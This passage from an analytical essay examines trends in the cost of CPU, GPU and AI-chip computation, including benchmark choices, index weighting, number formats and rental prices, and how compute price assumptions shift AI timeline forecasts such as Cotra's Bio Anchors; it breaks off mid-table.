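The paper gives its rates of decline in "percent", but they are measured in base-10 log points, or hundredths of an order of magnitude. A decline of 10 points a year means a tenfold decline in ten years. Dividing 30.1 by the rate gives the doubling time of price-performance in years.

Nordhaus used natural logs and Coyle and Hampton used base-10 logs, so their figures are comparable with his only after being multiplied by 2.303. Their average of 19.5 for 2000 to 2005 converts to 44.9, about three-quarters of his 60.8 for 1995 to 2006. Without the conversion, it would appear to be about a third.

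| CPU test | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer, rate | 25.4 (1.2 years) | 10.9 (2.8 years) | 5.1 (5.9 years) |
| Integer, speed | 11.0 (2.7 years) | 6.2 (4.8 years) | 2.4 (12.5 years) |
| Floating-point, rate | 26.0 (1.2 years) | 10.4 (2.9 years) | 4.2 (7.2 years) |
| Floating-point, speed | 15.5 (1.9 years) | 8.3 (3.6 years) | −6.1 (halves in 5.0 years) |
| Average of the four | 19.5 (1.5 years) | 9.0 (3.4 years) | 1.4 (21 years) |

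*Annual fall in the cost of computation in base-10 log points, with the doubling time of price-performance in brackets.*

After 2015, computation per dollar grew 12 percent a year on the integer rate test and shrank 13 percent a year on the floating-point speed test. Over the whole period from 2000 to 2022, these rates imply that computation became about 530 times cheaper on the integer test and 15 times cheaper on the floating-point test.

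The average for 2015 to 2022 depends heavily on the floating-point speed test. Without it, the average fall is 3.9 points a year and the doubling time is 7.7 years instead of 21. Even with all four tests, the 95 percent interval for the average runs from 0.3 to 2.5 points, which corresponds to doubling times between 12 and 93 years.

### Why floating-point speed became more expensive

Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy computing raised the price of machines with good floating-point performance, and that pandemic shortages raised it further. But they also ran separate regressions on performance alone, which make it unlikely that a change in chip prices explains the whole result.

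Floating-point speed rose 5.8 points a year after 2015. For the cost per unit of that speed to rise 6.1 points a year, chip prices would have had to rise 11.9 points, or about 32 percent, a year. The same calculation for integer speed implies a price rise of only 3 percent a year. A chip has the same price whichever benchmark is used, so much of this difference must come from the data.

One likely cause is that few chips have price data. The performance regression for floating-point speed has 4,902 observations, but the cost regression has only 208. If the chips with price data were unusually slow or expensive, the estimated cost trend would differ from the market's.

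The way the suites are joined could also contribute. For floating-point speed, the Cisco server gives a conversion factor of only 1.3 between the 2017 and 2006 suites, compared with 7 to 10 for the other three tests. If this server got an unusually large speedup from splitting floating-point programs across its cores, the factor is too low for other machines and understates their speed after 2017.

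The choice of chips probably affects the early years too. From 2000 to 2005, performance grew almost equally on the integer rate and speed tests, at 12.2 and 12.5 points a year, but cost fell more than twice as fast on the rate test. The gap between the tests therefore does not come only from the rate test running many tasks at once while the speed test runs one.

### When progress slowed

The cost data show statistically significant slowdowns after both 2005 and 2015 on every test except integer speed. The summary of the journal version, *21st century progress in computing* (2023), instead dates the slowdown to "since 2010, but not earlier", and the working paper's summary puts it in the mid-2010s. Performance on the rate tests grew faster from 2005 to 2015 than before, which fits the later date better. The earlier slowdown in cost on those tests therefore came from prices, or from a change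 in which chips had prices.

Other analyses of SPEC scores also find that performance growth has slowed. Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026) fitted a separate trend to each suite's integer results. Annual growth was 26 percent on the 1992 and 1995 suites, 14 percent on the next two and 10.5 percent on the 2017 suite. Wang and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to integer speed. On that curve, the doubling that ended in December 1999 took 17 months, while the one that ended in October 2020 took 66 months. The slowdown is therefore fairly certain, but it is unclear whether it happened in steps or gradually.

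AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in Geekbench score per CPU price* provides a partial check on cost from another benchmark. It divided multi-core scores by price and tracked the 95th percentile each year. This measure grew about 16 percent a year from 2006 to 2020. Coyle and Hampton's four-test average implies the same rate over those years, but their integer rate test, which is closer to a multi-core score, implies 23 percent.

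The recent rate also depends on the breakpoints. As a robustness check, Coyle and Hampton moved them to 2006, 2013 and 2017. With the new breakpoints, average CPU cost rises 2.0 points a year from 2013 to 2017 and falls 6.4 points a year from 2017 to 2022. Extending the latest segment gives a tenfold gain in 71 years with the original breakpoints but in 16 years with the new ones.

The official index that the paper uses for comparison fell only 2.6 points a year from 2000 to 2005, or about 6 percent, but it covers "other semiconductor devices", including parts such as wafers and heat sinks. The official index for microprocessors, which Byrne and colleagues studied, fell 48 percent a year from 2000 to 2004, slightly faster than the 44 percent annual fall on Coyle and Hampton's integer rate test. The paper's comparison therefore does not show that official statistics missed the fall in processor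 prices in those years.

### Three guesses about GPU use

For GPUs, Coyle and Hampton use Epoch AI's data on 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar. The cost of GPU computation fell 14.2 points a year from 2006 to 2015 and 8.1 points a year from 2015 to 2022.

An index that combines CPUs and GPUs needs weights that reflect how much people use each. Hampton (2023), in *The cost of computing and the productivity puzzle*, writes that "no direct evidence exists on this question" and therefore tries three sets of weights. In two of them, GPUs start at 1 percent of use in 2006. Their share grows by 10 percent a year in one set, reaching about 5 percent by the end of the period, and by 30 percent a year in the other, reaching about 50 percent. The third set follows GPUs' share of performance in the Top500, a list of the most powerful supercomputers, and ends at 45 percent.

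| Index | Annual fall, 2015–2022 | Doubling time (years) | Years to a tenfold gain | Annual fall, 2017–2022, other breakpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs only | 1.4 | 21 | 71 | 6.4 |
| Low GPU share | 1.9 | 16 | 54 | 6.6 |
| Supercomputer shares | 5.9 | 5.1 | 17 | 8.4 |
| Fast-growing GPU share | 8.3 | 3.6 | 12 | 12.7 |
| GPUs only | 8.1 | 3.7 | 12 | 6.2 |

*Falls in base-10 log points.*

The supercomputer shares come from real machines, but the owners of those machines are not typical buyers. The other two sets of weights are assumptions, and there is no way to tell from the study which is most accurate because it has no data on quantities. The weights matter more than most of the choices in the CPU series. Switching between the low and fast-growing shares changes the time needed for a tenfold gain by 42 years.

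### How an index can fall faster than everything in it

With a fast-growing GPU share, the combined index falls 8.3 points a year, faster than either CPU costs (1.4) or GPU costs (8.1). The gap is larger with the other breakpoints, where the index falls 12.7 points a year and neither CPU nor GPU costs fall more than 6.4.

The cause is a composition effect. Suppose a calculation costs $1 on a CPU and 10 cents on a GPU. If the GPU's weight rises from 10 to 50 percent while both prices stay the same, an index that takes the weighted geometric mean of the two prices falls 60 percent, from 79 to 32 cents.

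Coyle and Hampton do not print their averaging formula, but a weighted average of log costs, with both series set to 1 in January 2006, nearly reproduces their results. For the low GPU share, it gives the published fall of 1.9 points a year. If *w* is the GPU weight, the index's annual fall is approximately

(1 − *w*) × CPU fall + *w* × GPU fall + rise in *w* × log gap between CPU and GPU cost

The sum of the first two terms always lies between the CPU and GPU rates. The third term, which comes from the change in weights, can push the total above both. By January 2015, the GPU series had fallen three times as far as the CPU series since 2006, and by 2022 nearly nine times as far. Each percentage point of weight moved to GPUs therefore lowered the index more in later years.

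| Year | GPU weight, start to end of year | Fall from cheaper chips | Fall from changing weights | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 11% to 14% | 2.2 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| 2018 | 23% to 30% | 3.2 | 4.9 | 8.1 |
| 2020 | 39% to 51% | 4.4 | 9.9 | 14.3 |

*Reconstruction of the index with a fast-growing GPU share, in base-10 log points.*

The published 8.3 is therefore an average over years in which the index fell faster and faster, mostly because the weights were changing. Changing weights cannot keep speeding up the decline, because a GPU share of 50 percent that grows 30 percent a year reaches 100 percent in less than three years. After that, the index can fall only as fast as GPU costs. If the share stayed at 50 percent, the index would fall 4.7 points a year at the 2015–2022 rates, a doubling time of 6.4 years.

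The size of the composition effect also depends on the date at which the two series are set equal. With January 2015 as the base instead of January 2006, the changing weights would contribute 4.3 points in 2020 instead of 9.9. Neither date is inherently correct, because the study measures CPUs with SPEC scores and GPUs in FLOP/s. Finding the true gap would require timing the same work on both types of chip.

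### When switching chips counts as progress

Buyers do switch to GPUs, so an index should not always exclude the effect of switching. A company that moves an existing job from CPUs to GPUs and gets the same result for less money gains as much as if its old chips had become cheaper. The gain is the difference in cost on that job, after subtracting the cost of rewriting the software, and the company gets it only once.

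Other changes in the weights save nobody money. If a company buys GPUs to train an AI model that it would never have trained on CPUs, the GPU share rises but no existing job becomes cheaper. A developer that already used only GPUs in 2015 also saves nothing when other buyers switch to them. The relevant series is the GPU one for that developer and the CPU one for a firm whose software cannot use GPUs.

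A forecaster who wants to include switching can add it as a separate, one-time gain. This requires estimating how much work will move and how much each job will save, but it avoids treating a temporary change in weights as a permanent growth rate.

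## AI chips: number format, price and averaging

Coyle and Hampton took their GPU trend from a single dataset, but researchers who study largely the same chips report very different trends. AI Impacts (2017) tracked the GPUs that offered the most computing per dollar. Epoch AI did the same in 2022 with more chips, and also measured the average GPU. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers only Nvidia's datacenter GPUs. Epoch AI's 2026 index weights chips by spending, while an older Epoch AI series follows leading GPUs one by one.

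| Study | Chips | Performance measure | Price | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Best-value GPUs to 2017 | Peak FP32 speed | Launch price | 3.0–4.8 |
| AI Impacts | Near-best-value GPUs to 2017 | PassMark score | Price at the time | 3.7 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | Best-value GPU each month, 2006–2021 | Peak FP32 speed | Recorded price | 2.95 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | All 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | Peak FP32 speed | Recorded price | 2.46 |
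| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 GPUs used in machine learning | Peak FP32 speed | Recorded price | 2.07 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia datacenter GPUs, 2007–2025 | Peak FP32 speed | Launch price, nominal | 2.5 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia datacenter GPUs, 2007–2025 | Peak FP16 speed | Launch price, nominal | 2.0 |
| Epoch AI, leading GPUs | Leading datacenter GPUs | Peak speed | One eighth of an eight-GPU server | 2.2 |
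| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 AI chips, 2023–2025, weighted by spending | Peak speed × bits | Purchase price or production cost | 1.7 |

*Time for performance per dollar to double.*

### The best chip and the average chip

AI Impacts checked whether computing was still getting ten times cheaper every four years, as it had for the previous quarter of a century. The group took peak speeds and launch prices from Wikipedia for Nvidia and AMD GPUs and Intel's Xeon Phi processors. The best peak speed per dollar had improved at a rate equivalent to tenfold every 10 to 16 years. Its second dataset came from archived PassMark pages that list GPUs by value for money. The group used the 95th percentile of the top 50, because the cheapest entries looked like errors, and found a tenfold gain every 12 years.

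A record this short needs to be more accurate than one that covers a century. Grace (2017), in *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow*, points out that errors of three orders of magnitude hardly matter when a trend crosses ten or fifteen, but that much smaller errors could hide several years of GPU progress. AI Impacts also warned that its remaining errors probably favoured believable results, because its researchers looked for mistakes when a result seemed unbelievable.

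Epoch AI's 2022 study suggests that the slow rate came largely from following the best-value chips. In its data, the best value available each month improved tenfold every 9.8 years, close to the fast end of AI Impacts' range, while the average GPU's value improved tenfold every 8.2 years. Over 15 years, these rates give a 34-fold gain for the best chips and a 69-fold gain for the average one, so the ratio between the two halved. The average cannot overtake the best, so it must eventually stop catching up. A forecaster who extends the faster trend for several decades is therefore assuming that the best chips will start to improve faster too.

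GPUs used in machine learning improved faster still. Older papers used GPUs of middling value for money, while recent ones used some of the best value on sale. Epoch AI suggests that laboratories may have spent more on top GPUs, in which case part of this trend comes from better purchasing. The difference may also be due to chance, since with only 26 chips the 95 percent interval for the doubling time runs from 1.54 to 3.13 years, which includes the estimates for both other groups.

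In 2022, Epoch AI's best estimate of the doubling time was about 2.5 years, and it considered anything below 2 years implausible. Its 2026 index doubles every 1.7 years, and much of the difference comes from what the newer index counts.

### Faster chips at higher prices

Del Sozzo and colleagues collected specifications for 102 Nvidia datacenter GPUs and fitted an exponential trend to each specification. They could find launch prices for only about two-thirds of the GPUs, because large customers negotiate privately and Nvidia rarely publishes a price.

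| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) | Growth per dollar per year | Doubling time per dollar (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 62% | 1.43 | 41% | 2.0 |
| FP32 speed | 51% | 1.67 | 31% | 2.5 |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.29 | 9% | 8.0 |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.41 | 8% | 9.2 |

The columns differ because launch prices rose 15 percent a year. A forecaster who wants to know what a budget will buy needs the growth rate of speed per dollar. At these rates, FP16 speed grows a thousandfold in 14 years, while FP16 speed per dollar takes 20 years.

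Dividing by price also removes much of the disagreement between studies. Rahman reported for Epoch AI in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that FP16 speed grew 36 percent a year, 26 points below the rate for Nvidia's datacenter GPUs. Rahman (2024) found in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* that performance per dollar grew around 30 percent a year, only 11 points below Del Sozzo and colleagues' FP16 figure and almost the same as their FP32 figure. Expensive datacenter chips gained speed faster than other hardware, but their prices also rose faster, which offset much of the difference.

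Part of the remaining gap comes from Tensor Cores, which are circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers at once. Nvidia added them for FP16 in 2017 and for 32-bit work in 2020. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis measured speed with and without such circuits as separate trends. Del Sozzo and colleagues combined them in one series, arguing that these and other circuits share limited space on a chip. Their FP16 series also uses FP32 speeds for chips before 2016, which had no FP16 hardware.

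They estimate that FP16 hardware and Tensor Cores together raised FP16 speed by roughly a factor of ten. A one-time jump of size *h* (in natural logs) halfway through a record of *T* years raises the slope of a fitted line by about 1.5*h*/*T*. With *h* at 2.3 and *T* at 18 years, the jump accounts for about 0.19 of the annual log growth rate of 0.48. Without it, FP16 speed would have grown about 34 percent a year, close to Rahman's 36 percent.

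Counting the jump makes sense in a history of AI hardware, because AI developers run their models on Tensor Cores. But extending the 62 percent trend assumes another improvement of this size in the next 18 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that their trends will continue, because several of the gains came from measures that may soon run out, such as shorter number formats and joining two chips into one.

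### Number formats and Huang's law

A number format sets how many bits a chip uses for each number. Halving the bits usually doubles the chip's speed, because shorter numbers need smaller circuits and take up less memory. According to Epoch AI, AI developers have moved to shorter formats as chips designed for those formats have become available.

The choice of number format can change a trend even when the chips and prices stay the same. In a 2019 analysis for AI Impacts, Bergal found that GPU performance per dollar doubled every 4.4 years in FP32 and every 3.0 years in FP16. For FP16 operations that combine a multiplication and an addition, it doubled every 1.8 years. Epoch AI gives little weight to the last figure, which it believes rests on nine data points. Our World in Data's chart uses only FP32, so it leaves out any gain from shorter formats.

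"Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, mixes number formats within one series. A 2024 version runs from the P100 of 2016, at 19 trillion 16-bit (FP16) operations a second, to the B200 of 2024, at 20,000 trillion 4-bit (FP4) operations a second. That is a thousandfold gain in eight years, or 138 percent a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that this is nearly double their own highest rate, 73 percent a year.

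Their 73 percent includes a feature called sparsity, which doubles a chip's peak speed if at least two of every four numbers are zero. The B200 figure includes it too, but the P100 did not have it. The thousandfold gain breaks down as follows:

- The move from 16 to 4 bits accounts for a factor of 4.
- Sparsity accounts for a factor of 2.
- The remaining factor is about 130, or 84 percent a year.

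Number format and sparsity explain two-thirds of the difference (in log terms) between Huang's law and the 62 percent growth of FP16 speed without sparsity. Most of the rest probably comes from the starting date. The P100 came out just before Tensor Cores, so the eight-year period includes nearly all of the one-time jump they brought and few of the slower years before it.

Gains from shorter formats will also run out. A 4-bit format can be halved only twice before it reaches a single bit, so at the usual rate of one doubling in speed per halving, this would add at most a factor of 4. Huang's law is a trend in speed, not speed per dollar, so it does not show how much compute a fixed budget will buy.

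### When a shorter format is a real gain

If an AI model trains equally well in FP8 and FP16, switching to FP8 cuts the computing cost by about half, which is as valuable to the developer as a price cut. If FP8 requires 10 percent more training steps, the gain falls from a factor of 2 to 2 / 1.1, or about 1.8. If the model becomes too inaccurate to use, there is no gain. Converting numbers to a shorter format also takes extra computation, and Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the methods often suit only particular data or fields.

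The trend has been much less favourable for scientific work that needs FP64. FP64 speed doubled every 2.05 years in Nvidia datacenter GPUs with many FP64 units and every 3.79 years in those with few. In the second group, FP64 speed per dollar grew only 5 percent a year. Nvidia's FP64 speed peaked with the H100 in 2022, and by 2025 AMD's top GPU was 63 times as fast as Nvidia's in that format. Nvidia was using the space on its chips for AI instead. In 2017, AI Impacts found that 64-bit performance per dollar had not improved in five years, and left it out of its trend for a similar reason.

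Epoch AI's 2026 index multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the number format, so a shorter format doesn't raise the score by itself. This measure, total processing performance (TPP), comes from US export rules. A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations a second in FP16, 2,000 trillion in FP8 and 4,000 trillion in FP4 has the same TPP in all three formats.

This metric understates progress for a developer who can use the shorter format. Suppose a developer moves from 16 to 8 bits over five years with no loss of quality, while TPP per dollar grows 49 percent a year. The developer's operations per dollar then grow 71 percent a year during the move and 49 percent a year afterward. Raw operations per second overstate progress for developers who still need 16 bits, because they include the doubling from the shorter format.

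### What the spending-weighted index depends on

For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI calculated

performance per dollar = Σ (TPP × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

with the sums taken over the chips it covers. Growth was about 6 percent a year until mid-2024, before purchases moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the index began to roughly double each year. The fitted average of 49 percent has a 90 percent interval from 36 to 66 percent.

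Epoch AI also published spending on the main chips and their performance per dollar in each quarter. Recalculating the index from these figures reproduces the published 49 percent and shows how much the result depends on two choices.

| Version of the index | Growth per year | Years to a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 49% | 5.8 |
| Without Google's TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 | 40% | 6.8 |
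| Nvidia's GB300 scored by its 8-bit speed | 40% | 6.9 |
| Both changes | 29% | 8.9 |

One choice is to price Google's and Amazon's in-house chips at what the companies pay to have them made, which leaves out a large profit margin like the one Nvidia's customers pay. At these prices, a dollar spent on a TPU v6e buys 2.5 times as much compute as one spent on a GB300. This affects growth because the TPU v6e and Trainium2 were absent in 2023 and took about 8 percent of spending by the third quarter of 2025. Removing them has the same effect on growth as repricing them to match the average of the other chips.

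The other choice is the format used to score the GB300, Nvidia's best-selling AI chip by late 2025. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the closely related B300 does 14,000 trillion operations a second in FP4 and 4,500 trillion in FP8. FP4 is therefore 3.1 times as fast rather than twice as fast, so TPP is 56,000 in FP4 but 36,000 in FP8. TPP is designed to be neutral between formats, but it favours FP4 on this chip. Epoch AI credits the GB300 with roughly 200 times the performance of the P100, which fits only the FP4 figure. Scored in FP8, the GB300 would offer less performance per dollar than its predecessor, the GB200.

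US trade policy affects the early part of the index. In 2024, buyers spent about $12 billion on the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export controls. It offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Without the H20, the index's growth up to mid-2024 would have been about 14 percent a year instead of 6 or 7.

The fast growth at the end of the series can continue only with newer or cheaper chips. By late 2025, the average dollar spent on chips bought 2.32 times as much compute as a dollar spent on an H100, while a dollar spent on a GB300 bought 2.33 times as much. Moving the remaining spending to the GB300 would therefore add almost nothing.

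### Epoch AI's trend for leading GPUs

In early 2026, Epoch AI's older series for leading GPUs showed growth of about 37 percent a year. Epoch AI divided the price of an eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight to include the cost of the server and its connections. It adjusted for inflation with a producer price index for the data industry, while the 2026 index uses consumer prices. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that FP16 speed per dollar for each year's top Nvidia GPU grew at a similar rate, about 38 percent a year before adjusting for inflation.

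Weighting by spending does not seem to be the main reason for the gap between 37 and 49 percent. By the 2026 index's method, the GB300 is 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was in 2016. That comparison involves no weighting, yet it also gives growth of 49 percent a year over nine years. Using the GB300's 8-bit speed lowers that rate to 42 percent, which closes more than half of the gap. Server costs and the choice of deflator may account for the rest.

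The 49 percent estimate also comes from only three years of data, during which buyers changed generations once.

### Peak speed and achieved speed

Every growth rate in this part of the literature except the PassMark one uses the peak speed from a specification sheet. AI Impacts accepted this because it believed peak speed exceeded real speed by a roughly constant factor. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, is a reason to doubt that the factor is constant.

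Suppose a job performs 100 operations on each byte it fetches. A chip that does 100 trillion operations a second and fetches 1 trillion bytes a second can run this job at full speed. After five years of growth at Del Sozzo and colleagues' rates, a new chip does about 1,130 trillion FP16 operations a second but fetches only 2.8 trillion bytes. It can run the job at 280 trillion operations a second, which is 2.8 times as fast as the old chip even though its peak speed is about 11 times higher.

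Developers can avoid some of this loss by doing more work with each piece of data, for example by handling many users' requests together. Achieved speed therefore depends heavily on load. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports two benchmark results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a newer system than those in Epoch AI's index. With five requests at once, the system produced 804 tokens a second, or 161 for each user. With 1,536 requests, it produced 48,929 tokens a second, about 61 times as many, but only 32 for each user.

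Measuring chips by peak speed can also leave out real improvements. According to the think tank IFP, Nvidia's H200 has the same processor die as the H100 but more and better memory, which makes it better at running AI models. Epoch AI's index uses the H100's specifications and price for both chips, so it records no gain from the H200.

To measure such gains, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index for Epoch AI that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold on this index, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of 8-bit speed therefore delivered about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Improvements in memory and communication evidently outweighed any growing shortage of bandwidth, at least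 for agents in that year.

### Buying and renting

Many AI developers rent their chips, so their costs can move differently from purchase prices. AI Impacts found that the hourly price of one type of cloud server fell from $1.17 in April 2015 to $0.62 in October 2017. At that rate, the amount of computing a dollar can rent doubles every 2.7 years, faster than AI Impacts' trend for the best-value GPUs. AI Impacts left cloud prices out of its trend because cloud computing cost around a hundred times as much as other computing in 2015.

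In 2026, the rental price of an H100 rose 22 percent, from $2.69 an hour in early August to $3.28 a month later, according to data from the trading platform Ornn reported by 정 (2026) in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The report attributes the rise to a shortage of newer chips. The increase cancelled about half a year of progress at the rate of Epoch AI's index. An index of purchase prices would not show this increase, and Epoch AI's index keeps a single price for each chip except the H100.

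Measured rental prices vary by source. In mid-October, an index of actual transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The cloud company Nebius had just raised its list price from $3.85 to $4.50, according to 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. The highest of these October prices is 64 percent above the lowest, a difference equal to 15 months of progress at 49 percent a year.

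Rental prices for newer chips rose too. Nebius raised its price for the B300 by 21 percent, to $9.50 an hour. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives market prices of $10.85 for a B300 and $9.52 for a B200 by late November. Ornn had put the B200 at $6.75 in early September, although the two B200 figures may not measure exactly the same thing. Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing capacity to keep pushing up the price of access to the most capable models if current trends continue.

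Using rental prices instead of purchase prices can also change how much a new generation seems to improve on the last. The B300 has 3.5 times the H100's TPP and costs 2.1 times as much to rent at Nebius's October prices. A rental dollar therefore buys 1.7 times as much TPP on the B300, compared with 2.3 times for a dollar spent buying a GB300. In FP8, the B300 provides only 8 percent more compute per rental dollar, although it also has more memory.

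Rental and purchase prices also cover different things. Renting an H100 continuously for four years at $2.74 an hour costs $96,000, while Epoch AI puts the 2025 purchase price at $26,000. The rent also pays for the server, electricity, building, staff and the cloud company's profit. A forecaster who divides a developer's rental budget by the price of a bare chip would therefore overstate the computing it buys by a factor of 3.7. At 49 percent annual growth, that error would put the forecast more than three years ahead.

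## How AI timeline models use compute prices

A timeline model estimates when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Many such models compare the computation a developer can afford with the computation the capability seems to require. These models use a price index to convert the budget into FLOP, so an error in the index moves the forecast date. The size of the shift depends on how much of the growth in the model comes from cheaper computing rather than from bigger budgets and better algorithms.

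### Brain comparisons

Early forecasters such as Moravec and Kurzweil asked when an affordable machine would match the human brain. AI Impacts notes that people often use the price-performance trend to work out when the hardware for an AI mind might become cheap. Kurzweil fixes the budget at $1,000 and the brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, so his date depends only on price-performance.

The 2023 AMD graphics card from the debate over Kurzweil's curve falls short of this threshold by a factor of about 250. Closing that gap takes 18 years if price-performance grows 37 percent a year, 14 years if it grows 49 percent a year, and 7 years if it doubles every 0.93 years.

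Training a neural network takes far more computation than running it once, so a machine fast enough to run a brain-sized program is not enough to create one. Developers can get more computation by raising their budgets as well as by waiting for cheaper chips. Later models account for both facts.

### Cotra's Bio Anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy published a report known as Bio Anchors. It forecasts when transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, will arrive. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives the report's results as a 10 percent chance by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

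Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI with the algorithms of 2020. She used six comparisons with biology, called anchors, and weighted each one. Three assume a neural network about as large as the brain and differ in their horizon, which is how long the AI must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. The others use the computation in a human lifetime, the computation in all of animal evolution, and the size of the human genome. Cotra then assumed that better algorithms would reduce each requirement, down to a floor.

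| Anchor | Weight | FLOP needed in 2020 (median) | Halving time (years) | Floor (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 3.5 | 10²⁶ |
| Neural network, short horizon | 20% | 10³¹ | 3 | 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 3 | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 | 3 × 10³¹ |
| Neural network, long horizon | 15% | 10³⁸ | 2 | 10³⁴ |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2 | 10³⁶ |

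*The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that none of the anchors is high enough.*

The other side of the comparison is the largest training run anyone can afford, calculated as spending multiplied by FLOP per dollar. Cotra assumed a budget of $1 billion in 2025 that doubles about every two years until it reaches 1 percent of the largest economy's output, then grows with that economy at 3 percent a year.

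The price series starts at 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020 and doubles every 2.5 years, up to a ceiling of 10²⁴. At that rate, it would reach the ceiling around 2078.

The 2.5-year figure comes from a choice between a short series and a long one. Prices had recently been halving only every three to four years. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives Cotra's reasons for expecting prices to fall faster than that. The older, faster trend had lasted much longer and had held through several changes of hardware, and Nvidia's new A100 chip was a big improvement on its predecessor. Cotra called her hardware price forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all her numbers, because she had not consulted industry forecasts or hardware experts.

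From 2025 to 2050, a 2.5-year doubling time multiplies price-performance by about 1,000, and a 3.5-year doubling time by about 140. A threshold that the faster series reaches in 2050 would come three to nine years later under the slower one. The delay is about three years if algorithms are still improving at that point, and about nine if they have reached Cotra's floor.

Alexander tried the 3.5-year figure together with several other changes, including lower spending limits and different weights, and the median moved from 2052 to about 2065. He also assumed faster algorithmic progress, which offset part of the delay, so his test does not isolate the effect of the price series.

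### A second set of inputs

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the XPT, superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) predicted quantities similar to some of the inputs to Cotra's model. When Hadshar put their median answers into the model, the chance that the computation for transformative AI would be affordable by 2050 fell from 46 to 20 percent, and the implied median date moved from 2050 to about 2090.

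The superforecasters' answers imply that price-performance doubles every 4.1 years instead of every 2.5, which lowers growth by 0.047 orders of magnitude a year. They also imply that spending doubles every 8.4 years, compared with Hadshar's figure of 2.5 years for Cotra, which lowers growth by another 0.085. Hadshar likewise finds that spending matters most and price second.

The price forecasts differ partly because their indexes cover different things. The tournament question covered the lowest retail price of a set amount of speed on a widely used processor. Cotra forecast the cost of machine learning, and expected chips to improve about threefold by keeping data closer to where they process it and about twofold by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. Spread over 17 years, this sixfold gain would account for the whole difference between the two doubling times. However, each gain can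 happen only once, and Cotra's rate continues for decades longer.

Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) quotes a related criticism by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who argued that the Bio Anchors model was overconfident because it used single values rather than distributions for the price halving time and algorithmic progress. Over 50 years, the difference between price halving times of 2.5 and 4.1 years grows to a factor of more than 200 in price, so a model that treats either value as certain leaves out a lot of uncertainty about later dates.

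### How the growth rates combine

Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. For a developer who buys chips, it is proportional to four quantities:

effective compute ∝ spending on chips × price-performance × training length × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose these grow by factors *s*, *p*, *l* and *a* each year. After *T* years, effective compute has grown by a factor of (*s* × *p* × *l* × *a*)^*T*. Setting this equal to the gap between required and current effective compute, then taking logarithms, gives

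*T* = log₁₀(required / current) / (log₁₀ *s* + log₁₀ *p* + log₁₀ *l* + log₁₀ *a*)

The years to the threshold are therefore the remaining orders of magnitude divided by the sum of the four growth rates. Training length belongs in the formula only if the price is a purchase price. A developer who rents chips pays more for a longer run, so spending already includes the extra time. Cotra used rental prices, so adding a separate term for training length to her model would count it twice.

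This worked example uses a gap of six orders of magnitude. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives figures for annual growth: effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7, with physical computation growing by a factor of 3.6 and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3.0. These figures come from a 2025 update of a later timeline model and are based on Epoch AI's data and companies' plans.

In Epoch AI's series for leading GPUs, price-performance grows by about 1.37 times a year. Epoch AI also finds that training runs of notable models have lengthened by 1.2 times a year since 2010. Growth in spending must then account for the remaining factor of about 2.2.

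| Source of growth | Factor per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3.0 | 0.477 | 46% |
| Spending | 2.2 | 0.336 | 33% |
| Price-performance | 1.37 | 0.137 | 13% |
| Training length | 1.2 | 0.079 | 8% |
| Total | 10.7 | 1.029 | 100% |

At 1.029 orders of magnitude a year, six orders of magnitude take 5.8 years. The next table replaces the 1.37 rate with three others: the 21-year doubling time of the average CPU series after 2015, the 1.49 times a year of Epoch AI's spending-weighted index, and the 0.93-year doubling time from *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*.

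| Price-performance | All four grow | Spending and length stop growing | Only price-performance grows |
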